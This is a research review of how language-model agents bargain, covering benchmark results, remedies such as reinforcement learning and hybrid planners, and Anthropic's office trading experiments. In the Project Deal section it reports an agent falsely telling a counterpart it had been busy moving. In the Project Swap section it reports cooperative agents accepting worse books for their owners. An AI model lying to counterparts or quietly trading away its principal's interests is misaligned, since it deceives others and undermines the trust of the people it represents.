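The division of the surplus depended more on which company made the model than on how capable the model was. When copies of the same model bargained, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's flagship kept only 27% when it sold to the other two companies' flagships. A model can therefore help create a large surplus and still be a poor choice for a selling firm.

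Some models also negotiate better than trained people. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues found that pairs of GPT-5 agents without a scaffold reached 96% of the attainable surplus in the job negotiation, while the business students reached 87%. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students, but several other models, including GPT-4.1, did significantly worse.

GPT-5 then negotiated with the students directly. When they bargained over the price of a property, it took 60% of the surplus in 68 balanced sessions, and its lead was significant with and without the scaffold. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its lead may have come from that role. In a second job negotiation, roles were assigned at random and the students had just been coached for that kind of task. They took 54% against GPT-5 with a scaffold, a lead that could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

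A model that matches students may still bargain less well than it could. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested different buyers against a GPT-5.4 seller. A much smaller, specially trained model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.41 on the study's measure of the surplus a buyer captures, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 as the buyer.

Yale has also announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement did not name the models or say which did best, so it can't yet settle any question in this section.

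### From two parties to many

Claude Opus 5.5 did well against one other party but not in the auction. With full disclosure and six messages, its haggling deals averaged 0.92 on the balance score, close to an even split. In the auction, six copies of it had to name their prices simultaneously and lost more than a third of the surplus.

The loss may come from the auction's single round rather than the number of traders. When Erdogan and colleagues allowed only two messages in the haggling game, one offer and one answer, the balance score of Opus's deals was 0.24. Opus seems to open with a greedy demand and become more reasonable when the other side objects, and the auction gave nobody a chance to object. Letting the same six traders see the results and revise their prices a few times would show how much of the loss comes from the single round and how much from the larger group, but nobody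 appears to have tried it with these models.

AgenticPay is better evidence about the effect of the number of parties, because its agents can talk in both the small and the large markets. Two of the three leading models did about as well with several parties as with one. This mildly supports using two-party tests to judge a model, though those scores were low to begin with.

All of these agents also knew exactly what a deal was worth to them. An agent acting for a person often doesn't know exactly how much that person values a deal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded books on behalf of employees, this lack of knowledge did more harm than poor trading.

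Two-party skills also carry over more easily to markets than to any other kind of multi-party negotiation, because each trade still needs only two parties to agree. None of the simulations with the strongest models of 2026 lets some parties impose a deal on another, as A and C can on B under majority rule. Sarker and colleagues' five-party game comes closest, since four votes can pass a deal, but it used small, inexpensive models.

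## Experiments on why models fall short and what helps

When a language model negotiates a poor deal, the result alone rarely shows why. GPT-4o's small gains in the chip game, for example, could have come from misreading the other players, offering too much, or a general habit of agreeing. Researchers have proposed four main explanations: models may fail to use what they know about the other side, make poor opening offers and concessions, make moves that are invalid or against their own interests, or behave too agreeably because their training rewarded it.

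Nearly all the experiments that try to separate these explanations, and most tests of remedies, involve only two parties. Researchers can often trace a bad result to a particular choice when there is one counterpart, but this is much harder with five, so applying the findings to larger groups takes some guesswork.

### Using knowledge of the other side

One way to test the first explanation is to tell a model what the other side wants and see whether it gets better deals. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, pairs of agents running Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, negotiated the sale of a car. A deal covered ten terms, such as the price, the delivery date and the warranty, and each agent had its own random weights for how much each term mattered. In some runs, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice never to concede on those terms without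 getting something in return.

The agents understood the list. Based on a second model's reading of their private reasoning, they were identifying the other side's main priorities with an accuracy of roughly 0.7 out of 1 by the middle of the talks. The table shows their scores, where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
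|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained. The seller's loss was small enough to be due to chance, but there was no sign that the information helped the seller. DeepSeek-R1 produced the same pattern, with the buyer up 0.070 and the seller down 0.016.

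Sellers used the list mainly to work out what to give away. When an agent moved its offer towards what it thought the other side wanted, it usually gained nothing on its own priorities in the same offer. When the two sides preferred different options for a term such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its choice 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got almost the same price as those who didn't, within $1,000 on average.

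The prompt may have contributed to this. Both agents received the line "Making a deal is important!" and an instruction to seriously consider any reasonable offer, which are in some tension with the advice to use the other side's priorities as leverage.

As a remedy, the researchers then had both agents plan each offer by naming a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". Deals did not become more efficient. Among informed agents, the average distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient deal was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller responded by offering to add the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each package made sense by itself, but the seller's reversed the change the buyer had asked for.

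The share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20% with the plan, which the researchers call a substantial fall in the deal rate. The rise could easily be chance, because two sets of runs in which neither agent had a list or a plan differed by about as much, failing 13% and 5% of the time.

Stronger models can use some kinds of knowledge very well. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models negotiate a single price with a program that had a hidden limit, degree of urgency and bargaining stance. The program chose its moves by formula, and GPT-5.2 only put them into words. Because the researchers knew the formula, they could calculate a near-optimal strategy and measure how far each model fell short of it. Next, they gave the models the exact probabilities of the program's hidden traits, given its behavior so far, and after that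 the traits themselves.

| Model | Shortfall removed by probabilities | Further shortfall removed by the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% |

(Claude Opus 4.7 exceeded 100% because the calculated strategy was only approximate, and the model beat it. The last figure for GPT-4o mini follows from the others that Zhang and colleagues report.)

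GPT-4o mini could not exploit the other side's limit even when it knew what the limit was. The stronger models could, but being given probabilities helped them much less than knowing the limit. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because certainty is more useful than probabilities to any negotiator. Still, the models' own estimates of the program's traits had sizeable errors, so replacing them with perfect estimates should have helped Claude Opus 4.7 at least somewhat.

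The first explanation is therefore too broad for the strongest models. They can act on a known price limit, but they have trouble acting on probabilities, and the Qwen and DeepSeek models had trouble with a ranked list covering ten terms. Erdogan and colleagues' exchange games support this, because exact knowledge of each other's values led several newer models to bargain for lopsided trades. An agent in a group rarely has exact knowledge of any other party, so it has to turn probabilities about several players into one good offer. The Bayesian agents in the chip game did this by calculation.

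### Opening offers and steady concessions

In the car negotiations, the final price tracked the first price named far more closely than how much either side cared about price, but this is only a correlation. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) varied the opening price directly. Buyers bargained over a camera that the seller first offered at $550 in one version and $520 in another. In a third version, the buyer named the first price.

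| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $445 | $432 | $423 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470 | $455 | $435 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481 | $476 | $486 |

Lowering the seller's opening price by $30 lowered the average final price by $5 to $15. Human bargainers also drift towards the first number they hear, so this anchoring doesn't explain why a model would do worse than a person. Some of the models' other behaviour looks less human. For example, one GPT-4o mini buyer offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and finally agreed to $480.

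For a comparison with people, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, used a house sale in which the seller would accept $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. They ran 100 negotiations between copies of each of four small OpenAI models and compared them with earlier human negotiations over the same house. To describe how each side conceded, they fitted an S-shaped curve to its offers:

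offer at turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here d is the middle of the curve, b is half the total distance the offers move, a sets how sudden the movement is, and c sets when it happens. The steepest part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. In talks of T turns, Shah and colleagues therefore define rigidity as

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

A rigidity near 1 means that a negotiator made its concessions in one short burst, while a rigidity near 0 means that it conceded at a steady rate throughout.

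| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

Human buyers made most of their concessions in about two turns of talks that averaged 5.6 turns, while GPT-4.1 mini buyers conceded a little on every turn. Shah and colleagues read this as over-compliance, but these buyers paid $225,000, the best price a buyer could get. Any poor bargaining was therefore the seller's, and the seller was a copy of the same model. Any price in the range creates the same $10,000 of surplus, so the models lost none of it, though they split it less evenly than people did.

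The buyers may also have been following instructions. The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print give a target price of $225,000, which is exactly where most of the models' buyers centered their offers. Fitting four parameters to about six turns also leaves a lot of room for error in the curves.

The researchers found better evidence of poor bargaining when they varied the time pressure and alternatives of one or both sides in six further versions of the sale. A competent seller should get a higher price when it can wait. With details of the house in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's median price was $225,000 in all six versions. GPT-4.1 nano's was $235,000 in five of them, including the one where the seller was desperate.

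Bergemann and colleagues ran a larger tournament, with 15,000 two-party negotiations among five leading models. (This is probably the set of simulations that Yale announced.) The model with the highest share of the surplus opened with extreme demands and then conceded at a measured pace. It also had the highest deal rate, despite holding out for more. As a buyer, the most accommodating model had the lowest surplus share and the lowest deal rate. The researchers didn't assign these styles, so other differences between the models could account for some of the results.

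### Invalid and self-harming moves

In the freight tournament, some models forfeited negotiations because they couldn't produce a legal move in time. Such failures have almost disappeared among leading models in two-party talks. Zhang and colleagues scored deals, surplus, beliefs and rule-breaking separately over 1,800 negotiations per model. They also tested three simple rules under which each new offer moves a fixed share of the remaining distance to the negotiator's own limit. For example, a buyer with a limit of $100 who opens at $50 and uses the 30% rule would next offer $65 and then $75.50.

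| Negotiator | Deals when a deal was possible | Surplus captured | Error in beliefs | Talks with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 0.228 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 0.212 | 1.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0.247 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 0.251 | 0% |
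| 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | – | 0% |
| 1% rule | 92.2% | 27.3% | – | 0% |

A serious violation was an offer outside the permitted range, an offer beyond the agent's own limit, or an action the rules didn't allow. No model committed one in more than 2.1% of its negotiations, which is far too few to explain the differences in surplus. Accurate beliefs didn't explain them either, since Grok 4.20 judged the program most accurately but captured nine points less surplus than Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the models closed nearly all the deals they could, and the models differed mainly in the price.

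Twelve of the 13 zero-shot models beat all three rules, and GPT-4o mini lost to them. This is a clear win over simple heuristics, but the rules were very crude. They ignored the deadline, which even the concession schedules of the 1990s took into account.

Moves that hurt the model's own side are still common in weaker models and harder settings. In the price negotiations of *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Llama 3.3 70B offered more than its budget in 15.6% of cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% of cases without reasoning and in none with it. When Zhang and colleagues added shipping and overhead costs to their test, about a third of the deals that GPT-4o mini closed lost money, although it had never broken its limit in the simpler version.

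The problem may return when there are more parties, even with newer models. In Sarker and colleagues' five-party game, for example, agents voted against their own interests. Adding up five issues leaves more room for error than comparing one price with one limit.

### Training that rewards agreeableness

Training on human ratings shapes much of how chatbots respond. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so this training might also teach a model to concede when it bargains. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, treat this as an established cause of poor bargaining, but they support it with research on chatbots' general behavior. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, call it a possible explanation.

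A direct test would have the same model bargain under the same prompt before and after this stage of its training. None of these studies does that, so the explanation remains a conjecture with some indirect evidence for and against it.

The best indirect evidence in its favor is that tone alone affects the models. Some of Zhang and colleagues' programs used wording that revealed their stance, while others used neutral wording. The wording never changed the programs' prices or decisions. Although the revealing wording gave the models useful clues, all 13 earned less with it, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of surplus. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much, while pressure made their play more erratic.

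*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate* provides evidence against a simple version of the idea. In its experiments, buyers faced sellers with different personalities. A buyer's score was the share of the bargaining range it kept, with 0 for failed talks and −1 for violations.

| Seller's manner | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | Specially trained buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.402 | 0.766 |
| Begging | 0.380 | 0.695 |
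| Insulting | 0.126 | 0.499 |
| Refusing nearly everything | −0.001 | 0.117 |

The researchers attribute the general-purpose models' results with the begging seller to "artificial empathy". But begging cost GPT-5.4 very little, and less than it cost the buyer that they had trained to drive a hard bargain. Insults and stubbornness did much more damage. (A seller who pleads may also settle for less, which could hide some effect of sympathy.)

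The short prompts in *Cooperate to Compete* also made models less accommodating, which suggests that training left them accommodating by default but still able to bargain.

### Giving the model a score to aim for

One remedy is to tell the model what counts as a good result. Oh and colleagues built a score for buyers, called MERIT, from three parts:

MERIT = 1.01 × S + 0.88 × N + 1.10 × A

S is the buyer's share of the range between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. N measures how far the buyer brought the price down from the seller's first offer towards the seller's cost, and A measures how closely the item bought resembles the one the buyer wanted. The weights come from 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations and picked the better one. The score predicted their choices better than profit did.

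Suppose a buyer will pay up to $500, and the seller has a cost of $400 and first asks for $550. A price of $450 gives S = 0.5 and N = 0.67. If the buyer gets the right item, A is 1 and the total score is 2.20. Paying the full $500 for it still scores 1.40. Failed talks appear to score nothing, so a buyer can raise its average a great deal by closing more deals.

When Oh and colleagues put the score into the prompt, models began to estimate the seller's cost and calculate what different prices would be worth. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as both buyer and seller, the average score for a single product rose from 1.35 to 1.84, and the deal rate rose from 76% to 99.8%. Dividing the average score by the deal rate gives 1.78 per deal before the change and 1.84 after, so almost all the improvement came from extra deals.

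Six newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved in a different way when bargaining with a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. Their average rose from 1.58 to 1.75 while the deal rate stayed at about 96%, so they must have got better terms. GPT-5.1 also improved with its reasoning mode on, from 2.00 to 2.13.

Some of this gain comes from the experiment's design, because the models were aiming at the same score that the researchers used to judge them. But the score also gave them something to calculate, which helped. Asking GPT-4o and Gemini to deliberate in the chip game, without such a target, improved their results little.

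Training on good examples also helped. Oh and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B on the negotiations that people had preferred. When the buyer could choose among several products, the model's score rose from 0.99 to 1.46, a slightly larger gain than from putting the score in its prompt. With one product, the training made almost no difference.

### Binding offers in place of free chat

Bergemann and colleagues had models make offers through a separate command and use chat only to talk, because it can be unclear whether a chat message such as "I was thinking of something around $400" is an offer. This format makes every offer, acceptance and refusal unambiguous, so a program can score it. They adopted it to make measurement possible and did not compare it with plain chat.

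Albayaydh and Zhao made that comparison using a problem in which an equal split earns both agents less than they could get. Two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The first values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the second values A at 1 and B at 2. Splitting everything equally gives the pair 300 points, while giving each agent all of its favorite gives them 400.

The agents negotiated first in free chat, then in a fixed format for offers and acceptances, and finally in the same format with a program that returned invalid messages to the sender. The table shows the share of the 400 points that agents reached when they made a deal.

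| Model | Free chat | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

In free chat, both models did about as well as an equal split. The fixed format clearly helped Llama 4 Scout, but the smaller model's improvement could be chance. The evidence is limited, with only 30 runs per condition and two weak models. The free-chat prompt also contained no hint to look for trades between A and B, so the format may not explain all of the improvement.

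Free chat did not cause many failed talks either. Three of Llama 3.1 8B's 30 negotiations appeared to fail, but when Albayaydh and Zhao read the transcripts, they found that two had ended in agreement. The program missed both agreements because the agents didn't put the word "accept" in the position it checked. Researchers who score free conversation automatically can easily mistake such scoring errors for bad bargaining.

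When Shah and colleagues removed conversation from the house sale and allowed only numerical offers, no model's median price moved by more than $500. Unclear language therefore can't have kept those models at $225,000.

Albayaydh and Zhao also tested whether three agents could divide five jobs among themselves. All three had to settle on exactly the same assignment within six rounds, and they succeeded in one of 24 attempts. Every version used the same strict message format, so the test can't show whether structure helps a group agree, but it does show that a strict format isn't enough.

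### Rewarding the money a model saves

Reinforcement learning has a model practise a task many times and strengthens the behavior that earns the most reward. Price negotiation suits it well, because a program can calculate the reward from the final price. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate*, a buyer with budget B who pays price p to a seller with cost C receives

reward = (B − p) / |B − C|

The buyer gets a reward of 0 if the negotiation fails and −1 if it offers more than its budget. If the budget is below the seller's cost, any deal gives the buyer a negative reward, so it should learn to walk away.

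The researchers trained a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters as a buyer of 802 real products. It first learned to open with very low offers. After about 12 rounds of training, its demands were so extreme that sellers kept refusing, and it then moderated them. From round 30 it became tougher again, but by then it was better at keeping the seller talking.

With a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70, the untrained model opened at $50 and raised its offer to $56 on its second turn. The trained model opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and bought the product for $30.

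| Buyer | Average reward | Deal rate | Share of range kept, deals only | Offers over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.839 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.438 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 0.370 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 0.239 | 10.4% |

The trained buyer earned more than twice the reward and surplus of Kimi K2 Thinking and the other models on this test, except GPT-5.4 with reasoning, which earned slightly more than half as much as the trained buyer. The paper's conclusion leaves out this exception and describes the trained model as more than doubling both for leading models.

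The trained buyer had also practised against the same kind of seller it met in this test. But the lead over GPT-5.4 reported in the previous section came against a seller it had never met. It reached a deal in 75% of those talks, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4, so although it took more for itself, the pair probably gained less in total. The published figures for that match contain an error, since the reward and the share kept in deals are both given as 0.408 even though a quarter of the talks failed.

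Bergemann and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in the two small models they trained. Imitating sample negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate, but the models lost some of the extra surplus. The researchers attribute this to a reward that was the same for accepting a bad deal as for walking away from it.

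In July 2026, Liu and colleagues extended the method to a seller with three possible buyers. The seller talks privately with each one. In their published example, it can send up to three messages to any buyer but only seven in total, so it can't send all three buyers the maximum. One buyer has a high budget, one a medium budget and one a low budget, and all three open with similarly low offers.

In that example, the seller has a stroller accessory that cost $18.75 and has a list price of $34.99. The buyers' hidden budgets are $17.64, $38.37 and $25.83. The first buyer can't pay enough to cover the cost, and the third could give the seller at most 44% of the profit it would make at the list price. However well it bargains, the seller can earn more than that only by finding the second buyer.

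The seller learned three skills during training, one after another. It stopped offering to sell below cost within the first 12 rounds, and then its deal rate rose from 46% to 62%. It learned to find the buyer with the highest budget and charge more only after round 30. Between then and round 72, the share of its deals that went to that buyer rose from about 56% to 97%, and its share of the possible profit in a deal rose from about 15% to 68%. On products it had not seen before, it beat DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.6.

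This comes closest to a multi-party test of training, but each sale in the market is still between two parties, and the buyers never talk to one another.

### Letting a program choose the offer

In a hybrid, a program chooses each offer and a language model writes the message that goes with it. The simplest kind uses a fixed concession schedule. In OG-Narrator, for example, the buyer's offer rises linearly from 50% to 100% of its budget. Oh and colleagues compared this method with models that chose their own prices, using the MERIT score for single products and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller.

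| Buyer | Model chooses price | Model with score in prompt | Rule chooses price | Deal rate with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.85 | 2.03 | 1.42 | 50.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.46 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.12 | 76.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.32 | 1.39 | 0.10 | 4.9% |

The hybrid came first with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash and last with the other two. Its deals were usually excellent, averaging about 2.75 each across all six models tested, compared with 1.64 when the models set their own prices. But nearly two thirds of its negotiations failed, often because the seller lost patience and left.

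All of these buyers used the same price schedule, yet their deal rates ranged from 5% to 77%. Most of that difference must come from what the models said or how they handled the exchange. Good prices don't help much if the model can't keep the other side talking, and a buyer on a fixed schedule can't raise its offers faster when the seller is about to leave.

A more ambitious hybrid adapts its plan to the other players. The best-known example is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play *Diplomacy*, a game in which seven players make private promises that nobody has to keep. As Bergemann and colleagues describe it, Cicero's planning module predicted what the other players would do, partly from their messages, then chose moves for Cicero and moves to propose to its partners. The language model wrote messages that fitted this plan. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice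 the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

Cicero is still one of the few strong results for language-based bargaining among many parties, but it was far from zero-shot. Its language model was trained on records of human *Diplomacy* games, and its planner worked only for that game.

More recent hybrids can build a planner from a description of the rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model turn a game's written rules into a Python program that listed the legal moves and calculated their effects. A search procedure then tried many continuations and picked a move. For games with hidden information, the model also wrote code to estimate what the player couldn't see. In nine of ten games, the method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves.

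This approach directly addresses two of the proposed causes. A correct program won't propose an illegal move, and the search turns uncertain beliefs into a choice, a step the models did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. It could also spare a firm from writing its own solver for every negotiation. But the ten games don't test whether it would help in a real negotiation, where the other parties may respond to an argument, take offence, or suggest an option that isn't in the program.

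### Which explanations the remedies support

The results of the remedies best support the explanation that models make poor opening offers and concede badly. The reinforcement-learned buyer opened with much lower offers and conceded more slowly. It kept nearly twice as much of the range as GPT-5.4 did, with the same deal rate. When it led to a deal, even a plain price schedule produced better terms than the models chose for themselves.

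Invalid moves cause failures in small models, but they are easy to remove. In both training studies, offers beyond the agent's own limit nearly disappeared within about a dozen rounds of training, long before the models learned to bargain well. Programs that check each message can catch many of the other invalid moves.

Models' trouble using what they know has been harder to fix with a prompt. Trade plans didn't help, and neither did giving Claude Opus 4.7 exact probabilities. The seller with three buyers learned to use incomplete clues to find the one with the most money, which suggests that practice can teach this skill. Search may make practice unnecessary where someone can write down the rules.

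None of the remedies shows whether models fall short because they are trained to be agreeable. Reinforcement learning changes a model's manner, opening offers and arithmetic together, so its success fits this explanation and the others equally well.

Most of these remedies help one party take more from another, which creates a further problem for groups. If A, B and C all used agents trained this way, each might hold out for its favorite deal until time ran out. A group would gain more from agents trained to find deals like Y-High, and their reward would have to include what every party gets.

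## Agents that trade for real people, and what the evidence implies for their use

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers told the agents what each deal was worth. An agent that trades for a real person first has to find out what that person wants, usually from a short conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run two experiments of this kind with its own employees.

### A week of trading in one office

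For Project Deal, in December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel, with no fixed format for offers. The employees could not step in or approve a deal.

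The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods. People rated the fairness of individual deals at about 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service.

Four markets ran at the same time, and only one had real consequences. In that market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get an agent running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Because the same people brought the same items to all four markets, Anthropic could estimate what difference the model made.

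| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of an item the agent sold | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price of an item the agent bought | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The median item cost $12, so these are fairly large differences. In one case, the same broken bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. (The price estimates may be somewhat too high, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities.)

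The price advantage only moves money from one colleague to another. If both sides of a deal switch from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects almost cancel, leaving a difference of 23 cents. The extra deals are more likely to have created surplus, though some may have replaced deals that a Haiku agent would have made.

People did not clearly notice when they had the weaker agent. After the trading, Anthropic showed everyone their results from all four markets without telling them which models had been involved. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Deals by the two models also got nearly the same fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06. But 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so a survey this small could easily miss a modest preference.

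Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models, because people chose their own instructions, while Anthropic assigned the models at random.

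Project Deal shows that a stronger model bargained better than a weaker one, and that people were fairly happy with both. But none of its four markets had people bargaining for themselves, or a simple program bargaining for them, such as one that lowered the price from each seller's asking price to their minimum over the week. So we can't tell whether delegating got anyone a better deal than haggling in person.

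Some of the agents' mistakes had little to do with bargaining. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another falsely told its counterpart that it had been busy moving into a new apartment.

### Six offices exchange books

In Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. Each employee chatted with an agent for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and the agent then tried to trade their book on a trading floor for one they would like better. The employees also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could score how well their agents represented them.

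(In 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a *Financial Times* report, the employees gave these rankings to their agents. Anthropic's own account describes the rankings as a way of scoring, which fits much better with its finding that the agents lacked information.)

The agents' rankings matched their owners' on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent typically got 27 or 28 right, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But an agent choosing between two books for its owner will still choose the wrong one almost two times in five, however well it bargains.

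Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners. It then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. According to 凤凰网, agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their owners ranked lower so that every agent could get one. Not every owner may want an agent to make this sacrifice, but owners would want to know about it.

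### What top trading cycles would do with the same rankings

To say that a market fell short, one needs a best outcome to compare it with, and Anthropic's statement of the finding doesn't specify one. A natural choice for swapping books is an algorithm called top trading cycles, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974 and credited to David Gale. It needs only each person's ranking of the books:

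1. Everyone points to the owner of the book they like best. People who like their own book best point to themselves.
2. If you follow the pointing from person to person, you eventually return to someone you have already visited. The people in this loop each take the book they are pointing to and leave with it.
3. Everyone who remains points to the owner of their favorite among the remaining books, and the process repeats until nobody is left.

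Suppose five people bring one book each. The table leaves out any book that a person likes less than their own.

| Person | Brought | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cookbook | Thriller | Own book | – |
| Ben | Thriller | History | Own book | – |
| Chloe | History | Cookbook | Own book | – |
| Dev | Poetry | Thriller | Biography | Own book |
| Ella | Biography | History | Poetry | Own book |

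Ana points to Ben, Ben to Chloe and Chloe to Ana, so all three get their first choice. Dev and Ella then point to each other and swap, and each gets their second choice. With only two-way swaps, Dev and Ella could still trade, but the other three could not, because no two of them would both prefer the other's book to their own. Language models could in principle propose a three-way trade in conversation, but someone has to spot it and get the other two to agree.

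When nobody ranks two books equally, the algorithm leaves nobody with a book they like less than their own, and no group could all have done better by trading only among themselves. Nobody can get a better book by lying about their ranking, so there is no reason to haggle. However, the algorithm doesn't maximise total enjoyment, and it may leave some people with the book they brought, which the organisers of an exchange might want to avoid.

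It also can't correct a wrong ranking. Suppose Ana's agent makes one mistake, believing that she prefers her own cookbook to the thriller. She then points to herself and leaves with the cookbook. Chloe can no longer get the cookbook, so she keeps her history book, Ben keeps his thriller, and none of the three gets their first choice.

Running the algorithm twice, first with people's own rankings and then with their agents' guesses, would therefore separate the two kinds of loss in an exchange like Project Swap. With outcomes judged by what people really like, the difference between the two runs would show how much is lost by misunderstanding the owners. The difference between the second run and the agents' actual trades would show how much is lost by trading badly. If Anthropic is right, the first difference should be much larger, and five more minutes of interview would help more than a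 better negotiator.

### Supply contracts and phone bills

PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) lists Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among the companies that run AI negotiators at scale, and describes the resulting supplier contracts as binding. It argues that no human team could handle so many deals. This is a good reason to automate small contracts that would otherwise not be negotiated, but it doesn't show that the software gets good terms.

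"AI negotiator" can also mean two different kinds of product. In the rule-driven kind, the company decides in advance which terms are open, how far it will go on each, and what it wants in return for a concession. A program then picks the offers, even if a language model writes the messages. Walmart was trying automated talks with suppliers by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a company's use of an AI negotiator doesn't mean that a language model sets its prices. In the other kind, a language model works from the company's goals and decides what to offer, as the agents in Project Deal did.

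A buyer of such software should ask which part of it chooses the numbers, and treat a vendor's savings figures as unproven until there is a fair comparison. The savings may look large because the suppliers that agree to negotiate with a chatbot are the ones most willing to lower their prices, or because the company started with overpriced contracts. Assigning similar suppliers at random to the software or to the usual staff would avoid both problems.

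Consumers are starting to use agents too. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* that personal agents in the United States search bank statements for forgotten or duplicate subscriptions, then contact customer service to get bills reduced. Insurers and phone companies had profited from customers who never complained. In some of these talks, the company may also be using an AI.

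### When a program should set the offers

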